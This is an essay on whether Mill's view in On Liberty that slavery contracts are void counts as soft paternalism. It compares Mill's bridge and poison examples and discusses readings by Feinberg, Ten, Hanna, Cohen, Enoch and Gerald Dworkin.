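# Is Mill's ban on selling oneself into slavery soft paternalism?

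## What Mill said about selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may never coerce a competent adult for his own good. In the last chapter, he approves of the legal rule that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void. Philosophers disagree about whether these views are consistent. Interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own good is paternalism, and Mill's approval of the rule looks like an exception to his rejection of it. One proposed way to reconcile the two positions is to read the rule as soft paternalism, on which courts set the contract aside because they doubt that the seller's consent was voluntary.

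Mill's discussion of slavery contracts is short, about ten sentences in the middle of a long paragraph. His example was hypothetical for his British readers. The economist Pérez Salazar (2021) points out in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* that people became slaves in the modern colonies through kidnapping or birth, and that in Mill's day no free person could lawfully have sold himself. Roman law had allowed this until the emperor Diocletian ended it, and a Roman master could call on public officials to bring back a runaway. In what follows, a slavery contract is an agreement of this Roman kind, in which one person gives another complete and permanent command over him and the law enforces it.

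### The harm principle

Mill sets out his general rule, the harm principle, in the first chapter. The only purpose for which anyone may rightfully use power over a member of a civilised community, against that person's will, is to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, whether physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". The rule covers both legal penalties and what Mill calls the moral coercion of public opinion. Others may still argue or plead with a man who is about to ruin himself, but they may not force him to stop or make him suffer for going ahead.

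Mill's harm principle covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties". He leaves out children, young people below the legal age of adulthood, and anyone else who still needs others to take care of him. He also leaves out whole societies that he regarded as backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it improved them. The principle would therefore not protect a child or an insane person who chose to sell himself into slavery. But Mill's seller is, as far as the text goes, an ordinary adult, so these exclusions don't explain the ban.

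Mill bases the principle on utility, which he calls the final test of all ethical questions, and declines to appeal to abstract right. He means utility in a broad sense that includes people's lasting interest in developing themselves. Liberty therefore has a purpose on his account, so he can ask, as he does in his argument about slavery, whether a particular use of liberty serves that purpose.

### The steps of the slavery passage

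Mill discusses the slavery contract in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, where he applies his principles to practical cases. He has just said that people may settle by agreement whatever concerns only themselves, and that they should generally keep their agreements, because otherwise nobody could rely on a will that may change. He then notes two exceptions. People don't have to keep an agreement that violates the rights of third parties, and the law sometimes treats injury to the people who made an agreement as sufficient reason to release them from it. Mill gives the slavery contract as an example of the second exception, which is one reason so many readers have taken his ban to be paternalistic.

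Mill begins his defence of the rule by saying that when someone acts voluntarily and harms nobody else, others should not interfere, out of regard for his liberty. He links this regard to the idea that a person's choice is a sign that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least bearable. The person's good is therefore generally safest if he pursues it by his own means.

Most choices leave a person free to choose again, but someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in that one act. According to Mill, he thereby defeats the purpose that justified letting him make decisions about his own life.

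Mill then returns to the point about evidence. After the sale, the slave's position no longer has the presumption in its favour that his "voluntarily remaining in it" would have given it. When a man stays for years in a hard, badly paid job that he could leave any week, his staying is some evidence that the job suits him better than his alternatives. A slave who stays because officers would drag him back provides no such evidence, so the original sale remains the only voluntary act that could count in favour of his position, however long the slavery lasts.

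Mill ends the argument by moving from what choices show about a person's good to what the idea of freedom includes. In his view, a commitment to freedom does not oblige anyone to let a person be "free not to be free", and permission to give away one's freedom is not itself freedom. A reader could accept either the point about evidence or the point about the idea of freedom and reject the other. Later interpreters disagree partly over which point Mill's ban rests on.

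Mill does not suggest in this passage that the seller is ignorant, confused or under pressure. He describes the rule as a limit on a person's power of "voluntarily disposing of his own lot in life". Anyone who explains the rule by doubts about consent has to base those doubts on something outside the passage, either other parts of Mill's work or general facts about the kind of person who would sign such a contract.

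Mill also says that his reasons are "evidently of far wider application" than slavery, although everyday life limits them, since people must constantly consent to some restrictions on their freedom. He thinks that two people who have bound themselves in matters that affect no one else should be able to release each other. Even when only one of them wants to withdraw, he thinks that perhaps every contract should allow some freedom to do so, except those about money or money's worth.

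Mill cites the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal service should be binding only for a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to do so. Mill finds this too simple, because a person who has encouraged someone else to build a life on his promise has obligations to that person, and parents have obligations to their children. But he denies that these obligations require anyone to perform the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". Mill was thus uneasy about a range of lasting commitments that includes marriage and has slavery at its extreme.

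### A void contract and a punishable one

Mill writes that an agreement to sell oneself into slavery would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion". He does not propose to fine or imprison the seller, or to punish the buyer. His words are narrower than the "ban" that commentators often speak of. Hausman (2018), for instance, calls Mill's position a prohibition in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* and counts it as paternalistic coercion.

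Mill describes a rule under which courts treat the contract as void, but nobody commits an offence by making it. A man could sign such a contract and serve his master contentedly until he died, and the rule would not stop him. It would take effect only if he wanted to leave, when no court or constable would help the master keep him. Mill's words about opinion extend the rule to society at large, so neighbours should not shame the man into keeping his word.

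Mill sometimes preferred criminal penalties to simply not enforcing such contracts. In a letter to the American economist Henry George, which Pérez Salazar quotes, he discusses Chinese labourers who came to the United States under contracts binding them to particular employers. He calls these contracts a form of slavery, notes that people keep making them even though they are legally invalid, and suggests making it a crime to enter into them. The sentence about slavery in *On Liberty* contains no such suggestion. Some interpreters conclude that non-enforcement does not interfere with anyone's liberty, though Mill speaks of "limiting" the seller's power.

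### Two passages in the *Principles*

Mill had already used the example in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. There he disagrees with people who want governments to protect citizens against force and fraud and do nothing else. He observes that enforcing contracts already goes beyond that, because a person can break a promise without having deceived anyone. His opponents might answer that a court that enforces a contract merely carries out what the parties themselves wanted. Mill replies that governments also decide which contracts are fit to enforce, and that they refuse to enforce some even when nobody cheated or compelled the person who made the promise. His first specific example is the contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, which the courts of his own country and most others in Europe would declare void.

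Mill names two possible grounds for refusing to enforce a contract: the interest of the person who made the promise, and the general policy of the state. He does not say which applies to slavery. The difference matters because a court that acts for the promiser's sake is on the face of it acting paternalistically, whereas a state policy may serve the public. Mill adds that allowing a single exception of this kind raises the same question about every contract. Legislators must then decide whether courts should enforce an agreement to work for very low wages or excessive hours, or one that ties a worker to a single employer for many years. They must also decide whether courts should hold a couple to a marriage that one spouse has deliberately decided to leave. In Mill's view, legislators cannot avoid these decisions.

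Mill comes closer to giving a theory near the end of the *Principles*, where he lists exceptions to the maxim that individuals judge their own interests better than governments do. One exception covers people who cannot judge for themselves, such as young children and the insane. Another covers a person who "attempts to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time. Mill argues that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only when that judgment rests on actual personal experience, especially present experience, so it fails when he makes the decision before having any experience and cannot reverse it after experience has gone against it.

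The reasoning closely parallels the argument about evidence in *On Liberty*. If people bind themselves for ever, or for a very long period, their carrying on is no sign that the arrangement benefits them, because they cannot stop. But Mill adds a point here that is not in the slavery passage, which is that the original agreement usually counts for almost nothing as evidence either, since people may have made it when young and without really knowing what they were taking on. This is the closest he comes, in the texts that bear on slavery contracts, to doubting the quality of the consent.

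Mill concludes from this that courts should refuse to recognise permanent commitments whose obligations the person making them cannot competently judge. If the law does recognise a permanent commitment, it should take every possible precaution to ensure that people make it with foresight and deliberation. Because the parties cannot revoke the agreement themselves, an impartial authority should be able to release them if they make a sufficient case. The demand for foresight and deliberation is an early version of screening consent, which means testing whether a choice is informed, competent and unpressured before giving it effect.

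This passage from the *Principles* may not explain the slavery passage in *On Liberty*, for two reasons. First, Mill's example in it is marriage, which he calls the most important of all engagements for life, and he does not mention slavery. The argument extends easily to slavery, because a slavery contract is about as irrevocable as an agreement can be and the seller makes it before he has lived a day as a slave, but readers have to extend it themselves. Second, the two books set different standards. The *Principles* treats non-interference as a general practice and allows exceptions when there is a strong case for them, while *On Liberty* absolutely bars coercing people for their own good. An argument consistent with the first book may therefore conflict with the second.

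### Hard and soft paternalism

Hausman notes that nobody had yet coined the word "paternalism" when Mill wrote, although Mill refers disapprovingly to "paternal" government in both books. Philosophers now distinguish hard paternalism from soft. Hard paternalism is interference for a person's own good even when his choice is informed, competent and voluntary. Soft paternalism is interference with self-harming conduct only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or only for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

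A lifeguard at a beach with a dangerous current acts as a soft paternalist if he stops a swimmer to make sure she has seen the warning sign, then lets her go once he knows she has. He acts as a hard paternalist if he keeps a sober, fully informed adult out of the water because the risk is too great. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave soft paternalism its standard form in 1971, and discussions often illustrate it with Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, likewise defines it as the doctrine that restricting a person's action can be justified only if the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way.

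The labels vary between authors. *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill by C. L. Ten available on the Victorian Web, uses "strong" and "weak" where most philosophers now use "hard" and "soft". But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin uses "weak" and "strong" for a separate distinction, between correcting how people pursue their goals and overruling the goals.

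Behavioural economists and the legal scholars who draw on them use "soft paternalism" in a third sense, which is the most likely to mislead. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) classes paternalism as soft when a government tries to improve people's welfare by influencing their choices without imposing material costs on them. Nudges count as soft in this sense because they change how options are presented but leave every option open, as when employees are enrolled in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein's distinction depends on the material costs an intervention imposes on the chooser, while Feinberg's depends on how voluntary the choice was. Physically holding a man back until he proves that he understands a danger can therefore be soft paternalism for Feinberg, though it is nothing like a nudge. From here on, "soft" is used in Feinberg's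 sense.

### The rival explanations

Four explanations of Mill's position compete.

- On the soft-paternalist explanation, which Feinberg developed, the state may refuse to honour a slavery contract because it cannot be confident that the person who signed it chose voluntarily enough.
- Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay of 1971, treats the choice as free and holds that the rule is a justified piece of paternalism because it preserves the person's liberty to make later choices.
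- Ten suggests on Mill's behalf that enforcement would help a master to harm someone who no longer consents, so that the harm principle itself supports treating the contract as void.
- Pérez Salazar argues that the real issue is whether society must enforce the property rights that such a contract would create, and not whether it may restrict the seller's freedom.

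## The unsafe bridge and what it permits

The main evidence that Mill accepted soft paternalism is another example in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, a few pages before the slavery passage. A man is about to cross a bridge that has been found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill writes that a public officer or anyone else might seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". He explains that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

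Mill uses the example while discussing what he calls the functions of police, the steps public authorities may take to prevent crimes and accidents. The fall would be an accident, because the man wants to reach the other bank and believes the bridge will hold him. Mill never says that the man is unaware of the danger but, as Ten points out, the example assumes it. Mill also does not explain why there is no time for a warning, and later philosophers have supplied reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man speaks only Japanese. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines that he and the passer-by share no language and that an interpreter will take time to arrive.

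Saunders uses the example in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* to argue that Mill's principle is really about harm without consent. Saunders stresses that Mill permits force here, not just persuasion. The force therefore needs a justification, and Mill's is that the man's own desires count against crossing, although the man does not know it.

### Uncertain danger and impaired judgement

Mill permits force only when the fall is certain. Where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", he holds that only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. A doctor on her way to a dying patient might sensibly cross a bridge that a sightseer ought to avoid, and a bystander can't tell how much the journey matters to the traveller. Others should therefore warn the traveller and leave the decision to him.

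Ten uses this argument against compulsory seat belts. Supporters of such laws say that wearing a belt is a trivial burden compared with the danger, but admit that a mountaineer's risks may be worth taking. Ten replies that some drivers dislike belts more, or mind the risk less, than outsiders suppose. He adds that people tend to see the benefits of a dangerous activity only when they already approve of it.

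Mill does not say what others may do when a man knows that a bridge will certainly collapse and steps on to it anyway. He says an informed person should be left alone when the bridge is merely dangerous. But Mill justifies seizing the ignorant man because the man does not desire to fall, and that reason does not apply to someone who has chosen to fall. Ten and Saunders take Mill to mean that the restraint must end once the man understands the danger.

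Mill holds that others may only warn a person of an uncertain danger, unless he is a child, delirious, or in some state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly. In those cases they may use force, since a warning is little use to someone who cannot weigh it. The last exception covers ordinary adults, such as a man storming away from a quarrel in a rage, but only while the state lasts. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, observes that Mill does not tie these exceptions to a diagnosis of mental illness. Mill instead describes what the person is unable to do at the time.

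### Defects in the decision

Ten explains what these cases have in common by separating two aspects of a person's conduct. The decision-aspect is how he came to choose, including anything that impaired the choice. The consequence-aspect is what the choice leads to, such as injury. Soft paternalism requires both a defective decision and a harmful consequence, while hard paternalism requires only the harmful consequence. The man at the bridge will be hurt and does not know it, so a soft paternalist may stop him. A mountaineer who has studied the route may be hurt too, but a soft paternalist may not stop her because her decision is not defective.

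Ten describes other defects in choice besides ignorance. Grief or addiction can weaken a person's control over a choice even when he understands its results. Pressure from others can also spoil a choice, though Ten thinks nobody can say exactly when it does. He cites an airline manager who caned an air hostess after she broke regulations. She had consented in writing because she would otherwise have been dismissed or lost her flying pay, and a court still convicted the manager of assault. Custom can create equally strong pressure. Some men fought duels only because they feared being called cowards, so a law against duelling gave them an honourable excuse to refuse.

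These examples matter for slavery because a seller who knows exactly what slavery involves might still be acting under pressure from debt or hunger. A soft paternalist could then object to his decision without supposing him ignorant. But if Ten's distinction is sound, a soft paternalist cannot treat the awfulness of slavery as itself a defect in the decision. The awfulness belongs to the consequence-aspect, and the soft paternalist needs separate evidence that the decision was defective.

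### Mill's rules for selling poison

Mill goes straight from the bridge to the sale of poisons, where a shopkeeper deals with many buyers and cannot know what each intends. People buy poison for useful purposes as well as for murder, so a ban would restrict the liberty of innocent buyers. Mill looks for rules that would still let them buy it.

Mill thinks the law may require sellers to label the drug as dangerous without violating anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing he has is poisonous. Like a shouted warning at the bridge, the label tells him of the danger and leaves him free to take the bottle home. But Mill rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always make the drug expensive and sometimes make it impossible to obtain for legitimate uses.

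Mill instead recommends what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record made at the time of a transaction in case of trouble later. The seller might have to enter in a register the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity of the drug, and also ask what the buyer wanted it for and write down the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. Mill expects such rules to make it considerably harder to misuse poison undetected without seriously hindering people from buying it.

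Mill's rules for selling poison are the closest *On Liberty* comes to a model for screening consent, because they check a sale without forbidding it. But only the label concerns consent, by informing the buyer. The register and the witness are there to deter or catch a murderer, and would not show whether someone buying poison for his own use had thought about what he was doing.

Mill takes the idea of the register from contract law, where formalities do help to protect consent. Courts ask for signatures and witnesses, he says, partly to provide evidence that nothing in the circumstances made the contract invalid. This makes it harder for a person who tricked or threatened someone into signing to pass the contract off as valid. Mill calls this practice "usual and right".

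Mill is much less tolerant of measures meant to discourage a choice. He opposes taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain, because he thinks such a tax differs from a ban only in degree. He also opposes limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, which he thinks treats working people as children or savages. His reasoning therefore allows warning a man that a bridge is unsafe, but not charging him to cross in order to deter him.

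### A walker who would rather fall

In his bridge example, Mill considers only the man's desire not to fall into the river. The man may also not want strangers to lay hands on him, and Mill does not ask which desire is stronger. Saunders notes that someone very averse to outside interference might reject a rescue even if it meant falling in. A passer-by who seized such a man would be acting against his stronger desire. If liberty consists in doing what one desires, that looks like a real infringement of it.

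Ten answers that the passer-by was justified in stopping the man so long as he did not know at the time that the man would object. If the man condemns the rescue afterwards, it would be wrong to stop him again, but the original rescue was still not wrong. Most people would rather be grabbed by a stranger than fall through a bridge, and someone with two seconds to act may reasonably assume that this man is like most people.

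A brother who knows the man's views, by contrast, would have no justification on Ten's account for seizing him. This follows from Ten's claim that this kind of paternalism promotes each person's good "as defined by that person himself". The conclusion is hard to accept when the man is about to die only because he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. But a soft paternalist who allowed the brother to act anyway would be relying on his own view of how much a life is worth compared with freedom from interference.

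### Hanna's objection

The philosopher Jason Hanna argues in "Paternalism and the Ill-Informed Agent" (2012) that a person's ignorance is irrelevant to whether others may interfere for his good. If they may stop an ill-informed man, they may also stop a well-informed man who makes an otherwise similar choice, as long as stopping him would do about as much good. Hanna concludes that people should sometimes accept hard paternalism openly.

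One of his arguments concerns people who are responsible for their own ignorance. Suppose the walker passed a warning sign and did not bother to read it. If others may still stop him because of his ignorance, it seems that they may also stop someone who deliberately chose not to learn the facts, which soft paternalists consider too much interference. If they may not stop him, on the grounds that his ignorance was his own fault, the passer-by must let him fall, which soft paternalists consider too little interference.

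Saunders suggests that others may perhaps treat a culpably ignorant person as if he had validly consented to the danger. This would be consistent, but it would permit them to let a man drown because he failed to read a sign. A more attractive option for soft paternalists is to distinguish carelessness from a decision to do without the facts. Someone who decides not to find out has chosen how much risk to run, whereas a man who is distracted and walks past a sign has not. Some cases will fall in between, but this distinction makes the dilemma much weaker.

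Hanna also distinguishes between voluntarily bringing something about and voluntarily risking it. Mill says that the walker does not desire to fall, but neither does a well-informed climber, who accepts the risk of falling without choosing to fall. The lack of a desire to fall therefore cannot explain why others may stop the walker but not the climber. Soft paternalists have to say that accepting a risk is enough to protect a person from interference, and explain why.

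In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision any less a person's own, though there may still be reason to offer people information. If Taylor is right, the walker's decision to cross is fully his own, and a soft paternalist needs a reason other than his ignorance to override it.

Hanna later extended his attack to the practice of screening consent. Feinberg had argued that the state may require motorcyclists to take a safety course, so long as it then lets them decide whether to wear a helmet. According to Cohen's review of Hanna's 2018 book, *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna replies that the course itself interferes with riders who do not want it. Either the state may impose the course for their own good despite their wishes, which is an ordinary paternalistic reason, or the course is impermissible too.

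Cohen responds to Hanna by questioning what counts as a reason. He grants that Hanna is right if all that matters is advancing people's interests. But a person may reasonably want to run her own life and bear the results, even when others could make it go better. She does not want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than have others prevent her from choosing. Cohen thinks she can reasonably ask others to disregard her welfare when deciding what they may do to her without her consent. This explains why others should not stop the well-informed climber, but not why they may stop the ignorant walker. Cohen accepts that soft paternalists may be less consistent than they suppose.

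Enoch's work on hypothetical consent gives a reason for treating the walker differently. He asks why it should matter that a person would have consented if he had known the facts. One objection is that such consent is not consent, just as a runner who would have won a race in other conditions does not get the medal. Another is that hypothetical consent is redundant. If the walker would have agreed to the rescue because he wants to live, his wish to live seems to justify the rescue directly.

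Enoch answers that people care about consent for two reasons. They want the final say over what happens to them, which he calls sovereignty, and they want their lives to fit their own deep commitments, which he calls non-alienation. Hypothetical consent can show that what others did to a man fit his own commitments, but it cannot give him the final say, because he never made the decision.

Cohen's and Enoch's arguments together give the best reply to Hanna. The passer-by who stops the ignorant walker denies him the final say briefly, but acts in line with what the walker cares about. Someone who stops the climber also denies her the final say, and acts against her considered view of which risks are worth taking. This difference matters morally even if the walker and the climber would benefit equally. The reply creates a problem for Mill, however, because it concedes that the rescue infringes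 the walker's liberty to some extent. It also does not support a rescuer who knows that the walker's deepest commitment is to be left alone.

### From the bridge to the slavery contract

Anyone who extends the bridge example to slavery has to account for several differences between the cases. The passer-by may hold the walker only long enough to explain the danger. Mill's rule about slavery contracts has no such end point, so a seller who listens to every warning, waits a year and comes back to sign again still cannot make a binding contract. Both cases do involve an outcome that the person cannot undo, since neither a drowned man nor a slave can act on second thoughts.

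The walker also lacks one fact, which a shouted warning would supply. Mill's seller knows that he is selling himself as a slave. If he is ignorant of anything, it is what living as a slave will be like, and nobody can tell him that as they could tell the walker that a plank is rotten. Such ignorance would at least explain why no warning is enough to make the contract binding. This explanation resembles Mill's argument in the *Principles* about lifelong commitments.

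At the bridge, one person judges another whom he can see, whereas the slavery rule covers every seller, including any who would pass a court's test of understanding. Saunders argues that a general rule might still rest on doubts about consent, since if officials cannot tell which people have genuinely consented to a grave harm, the state may be justified in preventing that harm in every case. Feinberg's standard gives some support to the same conclusion, because it requires a choice to be more voluntary as the harm grows worse. But these arguments depend on a claim about how often officials would misjudge consent, and the bridge example offers no evidence for it.

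A further difficulty is that Mill defines liberty as doing what one desires, so a man who desires to be a slave exercises his liberty by selling himself. Crossing the bridge would defeat the walker's wishes, but the sale gives the seller what he wants at the time. Mill therefore needs a different argument against slavery contracts, and he gives one based on the purpose of liberty.

### The textual evidence

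According to Szerletics, the "orthodox" view is that Mill rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism. He finds support for it in the bridge example and the exclusion of children, but calls the slavery contract a "puzzling" example for it. He also repeats the historian Quentin Skinner's warning that scholars often find more consistency in a classic author than is there. The soft reading would make Mill consistent, but given Skinner's warning, this is only weak evidence that he held it.

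Chapter 1 contains better evidence, where Mill says that the sphere of liberty includes conduct affecting others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". An agreement obtained by threats or deception falls outside that sphere, so Mill could have refused to enforce slavery contracts on the ground that many would be obtained this way.

Mill's discussion of gambling-houses also shows some concern about how people come to make bad choices. He considers an argument that the state may try to shield people from those who profit by encouraging such choices, so that they choose "on their own prompting". A slave-buyer has a similar interest in getting the seller to sign. Mill thinks the argument has considerable force but does not decide whether it justifies punishing the keeper of a gambling-house when the gambler goes free.

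Mill could thus have argued from doubtful consent, but he does not do so in the slavery passage. He calls the act voluntary and mentions no defect in the decision, although in the bridge example he lists the conditions that would allow others to use force. His reason, the loss of all future liberty, applies equally to a calm, well-informed man under no pressure. He also does not refer back to the bridge, or consider whether the signatures and witnesses he has just approved for other contracts might make this one acceptable. If he had been worried about consent, he would have had reason to explain why such checks would not be enough. The soft reading is therefore more convincing as an argument Mill could have given than as an account of the one he gave.

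Frank Lovett, a political theorist writing in Ten's edited collection *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), reads Mill as accusing the seller of a performative contradiction. By selling himself, the seller undermines the principle that would otherwise make the sale legitimate. Lovett thinks the argument fails, but he sees why it is attractive. Mill appears to reject the contract without second-guessing anyone's choice, whereas on the soft reading he does second-guess it.

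Another defence of the soft reading is that nobody who agreed to become a slave could be rational enough to take responsibility for his future. Szerletics mentions this argument but also quotes remarks by Mill that count against it. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill complains that people who do "what nobody does" risk being declared insane and losing their property, because juries treat every unusual detail of their lives as evidence of madness. A court that inferred incompetence solely from the wish to be a slave would reason in much the same way.

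Mill's remarks on Mormon polygamy in chapter 4 of *On Liberty* suggest that he did not set a high standard for voluntary consent. He thought polygamy riveted the chains of half the community, yet he wrote that it was "as much voluntary" for the women as any other form of marriage. He explained that custom taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many would understandably rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. If a choice made under that pressure is voluntary, so is the choice of a man who sells himself because he is poor. Wendy Donner, in the same collection as Lovett, finds it strange that Mill, who was so suspicious of conformity elsewhere, accepted the uniform choices of Mormon women so readily.

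Mill had other reasons for tolerating polygamy besides the women's consent. He was arguing against people who wanted to suppress it by force from thousands of miles away, and he denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised. He also said that other countries need not recognise such marriages, and he made his toleration conditional on "perfect freedom of departure" for anyone dissatisfied, which a slave does not have. Ten concludes that slavery is different because the slave gives up freedom completely and permanently. This difference concerns what the person gives up, so it would remain even if the slave had chosen more carefully than the wife.

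In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), published ten years after *On Liberty*, Mill gave much less weight to women's consent to marriage. As Lovett explains, Mill argued that many women did not accept their husbands' power but had good reason to hide it, since a husband could punish complaints with abuse. Those who did accept it had learned from childhood that they should live for others, and they had few alternatives to marriage. The soft reading attributes the same kinds of doubt about consent to Mill in the case of slavery. But he did not conclude that courts should treat marriages as void. He wanted wives to have equal rights and women to have access to all honourable occupations, so that they would not have to accept marriage on whatever terms they were offered.

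## Gerald Dworkin's argument from future freedom

In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defends Mill's rule while accepting that a man may sell himself freely, and perhaps even wisely. He thinks the law may still refuse to enforce the sale, because slavery would leave the man no freedom to make later choices.

Dworkin, too, defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own good. His examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and workers save for retirement. He also includes rules that frustrate people's plans without threatening a penalty, such as the rule that contracts for perpetual servitude are invalid. So in 1971 he counted refusing to enforce such a contract as an interference with liberty.

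### Two arguments in Mill

Dworkin begins with the puzzle of why Mill rejects paternalism in absolute terms in *On Liberty* when he allows exceptions to other moral rules in *Utilitarianism*. There, Mill accepts that people may sometimes conceal the truth to save someone from a great and undeserved evil, and that a stronger duty can override the duty to keep faith.

Mill's main argument, as Dworkin reconstructs it, starts from the claim that restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it must justify it. When conduct concerns only the person himself, the proposer cannot justify restraint as protecting others and has to appeal to the person's own good. But compulsion either fails to promote that good or does more harm than good. Mill supports this step by saying that ordinary people care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, and know their own feelings and circumstances far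 better.

Whether compulsion does more harm than good is a question of fact, and the answer may vary from case to case. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and critic of Mill, objected that nobody had proved that adults know their interests so well that compulsion can never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill assumed that everyone had the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Dworkin concludes that the utilitarian argument supports only a fairly weak presumption against paternalism. Stopping a man from selling himself into slavery might well do less harm than letting him do it.

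Dworkin finds a separate argument in Mill that could support an absolute rule against paternalism. According to this argument, being able to choose is good for a person whether or not he chooses wisely, and coercing an adult for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent. Dworkin cites Mill's remark that a man's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". He treats the slavery passage as further evidence that Mill held this view, because Mill's one exception there protects the power to choose.

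The slavery passage may be weaker evidence than Dworkin supposes. Alemany García (2005), in *El concepto y la justificación del paternalismo*, cites the philosopher Vinit Haksar, who argues that a utilitarian can judge what is good for a person by his future choices as well as his present one. On that view, Mill could refuse to enforce a slavery contract because the slave might later want to be released, and he would not have to value choice for its own sake.

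### The free sale and the freedom it ends

Dworkin thinks Mill's stated reason for the rule partly fails. Mill says that staying with a master is no evidence that slavery suits the slave. Dworkin agrees, but replies that the law limits the earlier choice to sell oneself. The seller makes that choice freely, so he may be right that the contract best serves his interests. For example, a father might sell himself to pay for an operation his daughter needs, and be right that nothing matters more to him.

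Mill's argument in the *Principles* about irrevocable decisions made without experience is a possible reply to Dworkin. Dworkin quotes it earlier in his essay but does not apply it to the sale. It would weaken the claim that the seller knows what is good for him, but it would not show that he acted involuntarily.

Dworkin's reason for the rule is instead that the law should preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. From this he draws what he calls a very narrow principle, that paternalism is justified only "to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned. Applying the principle means comparing the one choice the seller wants to make now with all the choices he could make as a free man during the rest of his life.

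Dworkin's reason for refusing to enforce the contract would be just as strong if a judge knew for certain that the seller had consented while sane, informed and under no pressure, because the seller would lose just as much freedom. By the usual definition, Dworkin's principle is therefore hard paternalism, even though it protects the seller's freedom rather than health or money. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) describes Dworkin as allowing restrictions that help a person lead a rationally ordered life, and objects that this abandons Mill's principle.

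### Consent as social insurance

Dworkin discusses impaired judgement in the second half of the essay, where he asks which restrictions people would agree to. He begins with parents, who override a child's wishes in the hope that the child will later see they were right. Some philosophers had extended this idea to adults by saying that coercion merely carries out a person's "real will" and so leaves him free. Dworkin rejects this as a disguise for coercion, citing Isaiah Berlin's warnings. But he thinks consent is the only acceptable basis for deciding how far paternalism may go.

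People sometimes consent in advance to being coerced. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower him. Most paternalistic laws lack such explicit consent, but Dworkin suggests that people who know they are sometimes irrational or ignorant would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by giving legislators limited power to protect them from themselves. This consent is hypothetical, so the test is whether fully rational people would accept such a policy.

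The Odysseus example makes it hard to object to slavery contracts merely because they bind people against their later wishes, since Odysseus, like a person who sells himself, asks others to ignore his future pleas. But Odysseus wants to hear the song and survive, and the ropes come off once the ship has passed. Alemany García reports that in a later book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin says the crew limit Odysseus's liberty but support his efforts to direct his own life. A slave's master, by contrast, can direct the slave's life for the master's own purposes and never has to free him.

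Insurance of this kind can cover voluntary choices as well as impaired ones. Most people will never want to sell themselves, so they would lose little by accepting a rule that voids every contract to do so, and the rule would protect them if they ever signed one in a bad moment. But it would also apply to someone who signed after careful thought, and for him it would be hard paternalism, even if he would have accepted the rule beforehand.

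Critics doubt that hypothetical consent is really consent. Alemany García discusses the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who argues that the only sensible way to decide which interference people would accept is to ask which is reasonable, so talk of consent adds nothing. Donald VanDeVeer objects that fully rational people might accept restrictions that a competent but imprudent person would refuse, so Dworkin's test could justify overriding ordinary adults too often. Alemany García thinks hypothetical consent can help to show whether paternalism is ever acceptable. But to justify a particular measure, he would also require evidence that the person is incompetent and, where possible, of what that person would want.

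Actual consent given later would be no more reliable as a test. Alemany García cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who points out that a person may prefer to stay in a situation he would never freely have entered, and that an upbringing can lead a person to approve of it. A slave who has grown used to obeying might thank his master for years of good treatment, but his thanks would not show that the courts had been right to return him when he ran away.

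### What the insurance would cover

Dworkin thinks that rational people would insure themselves against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Learning chess may permanently take up someone's spare time, but it will not ruin his life. Taking heroin may ruin it, although Dworkin notes that an addict with a cheap and adequate supply might still carry out his normal plans. Dworkin is especially concerned about decisions that destroy a person's ability to make reasoned choices later.

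A slavery contract is far-reaching and dangerous, but it differs from addiction in two ways. The slave can still reason as well as before, though he cannot act on his conclusions. And the sale is irreversible only because courts enforce it. Judges can make slavery reversible by refusing to return runaways, whereas no law can reverse the effects of heroin. However, a buyer will pay less for a servant who may leave, so the father who needs money for his daughter's operation might not be able to raise it.

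Dworkin also considers decisions made under extreme psychological or social pressure. His example is suicide, which people usually attempt when they are not thinking clearly and calmly. He distinguishes this from the social pressure that made men fight duels, though he thinks that pressure was a good reason to ban duelling. A man who sells himself in despair a week after his wife's death resembles the suicidal person, while a debtor who has thought the matter through is more like the duellist. The debtor may understand his choice well and still wish the law did not allow it, because his creditors could then not press him to sell himself.

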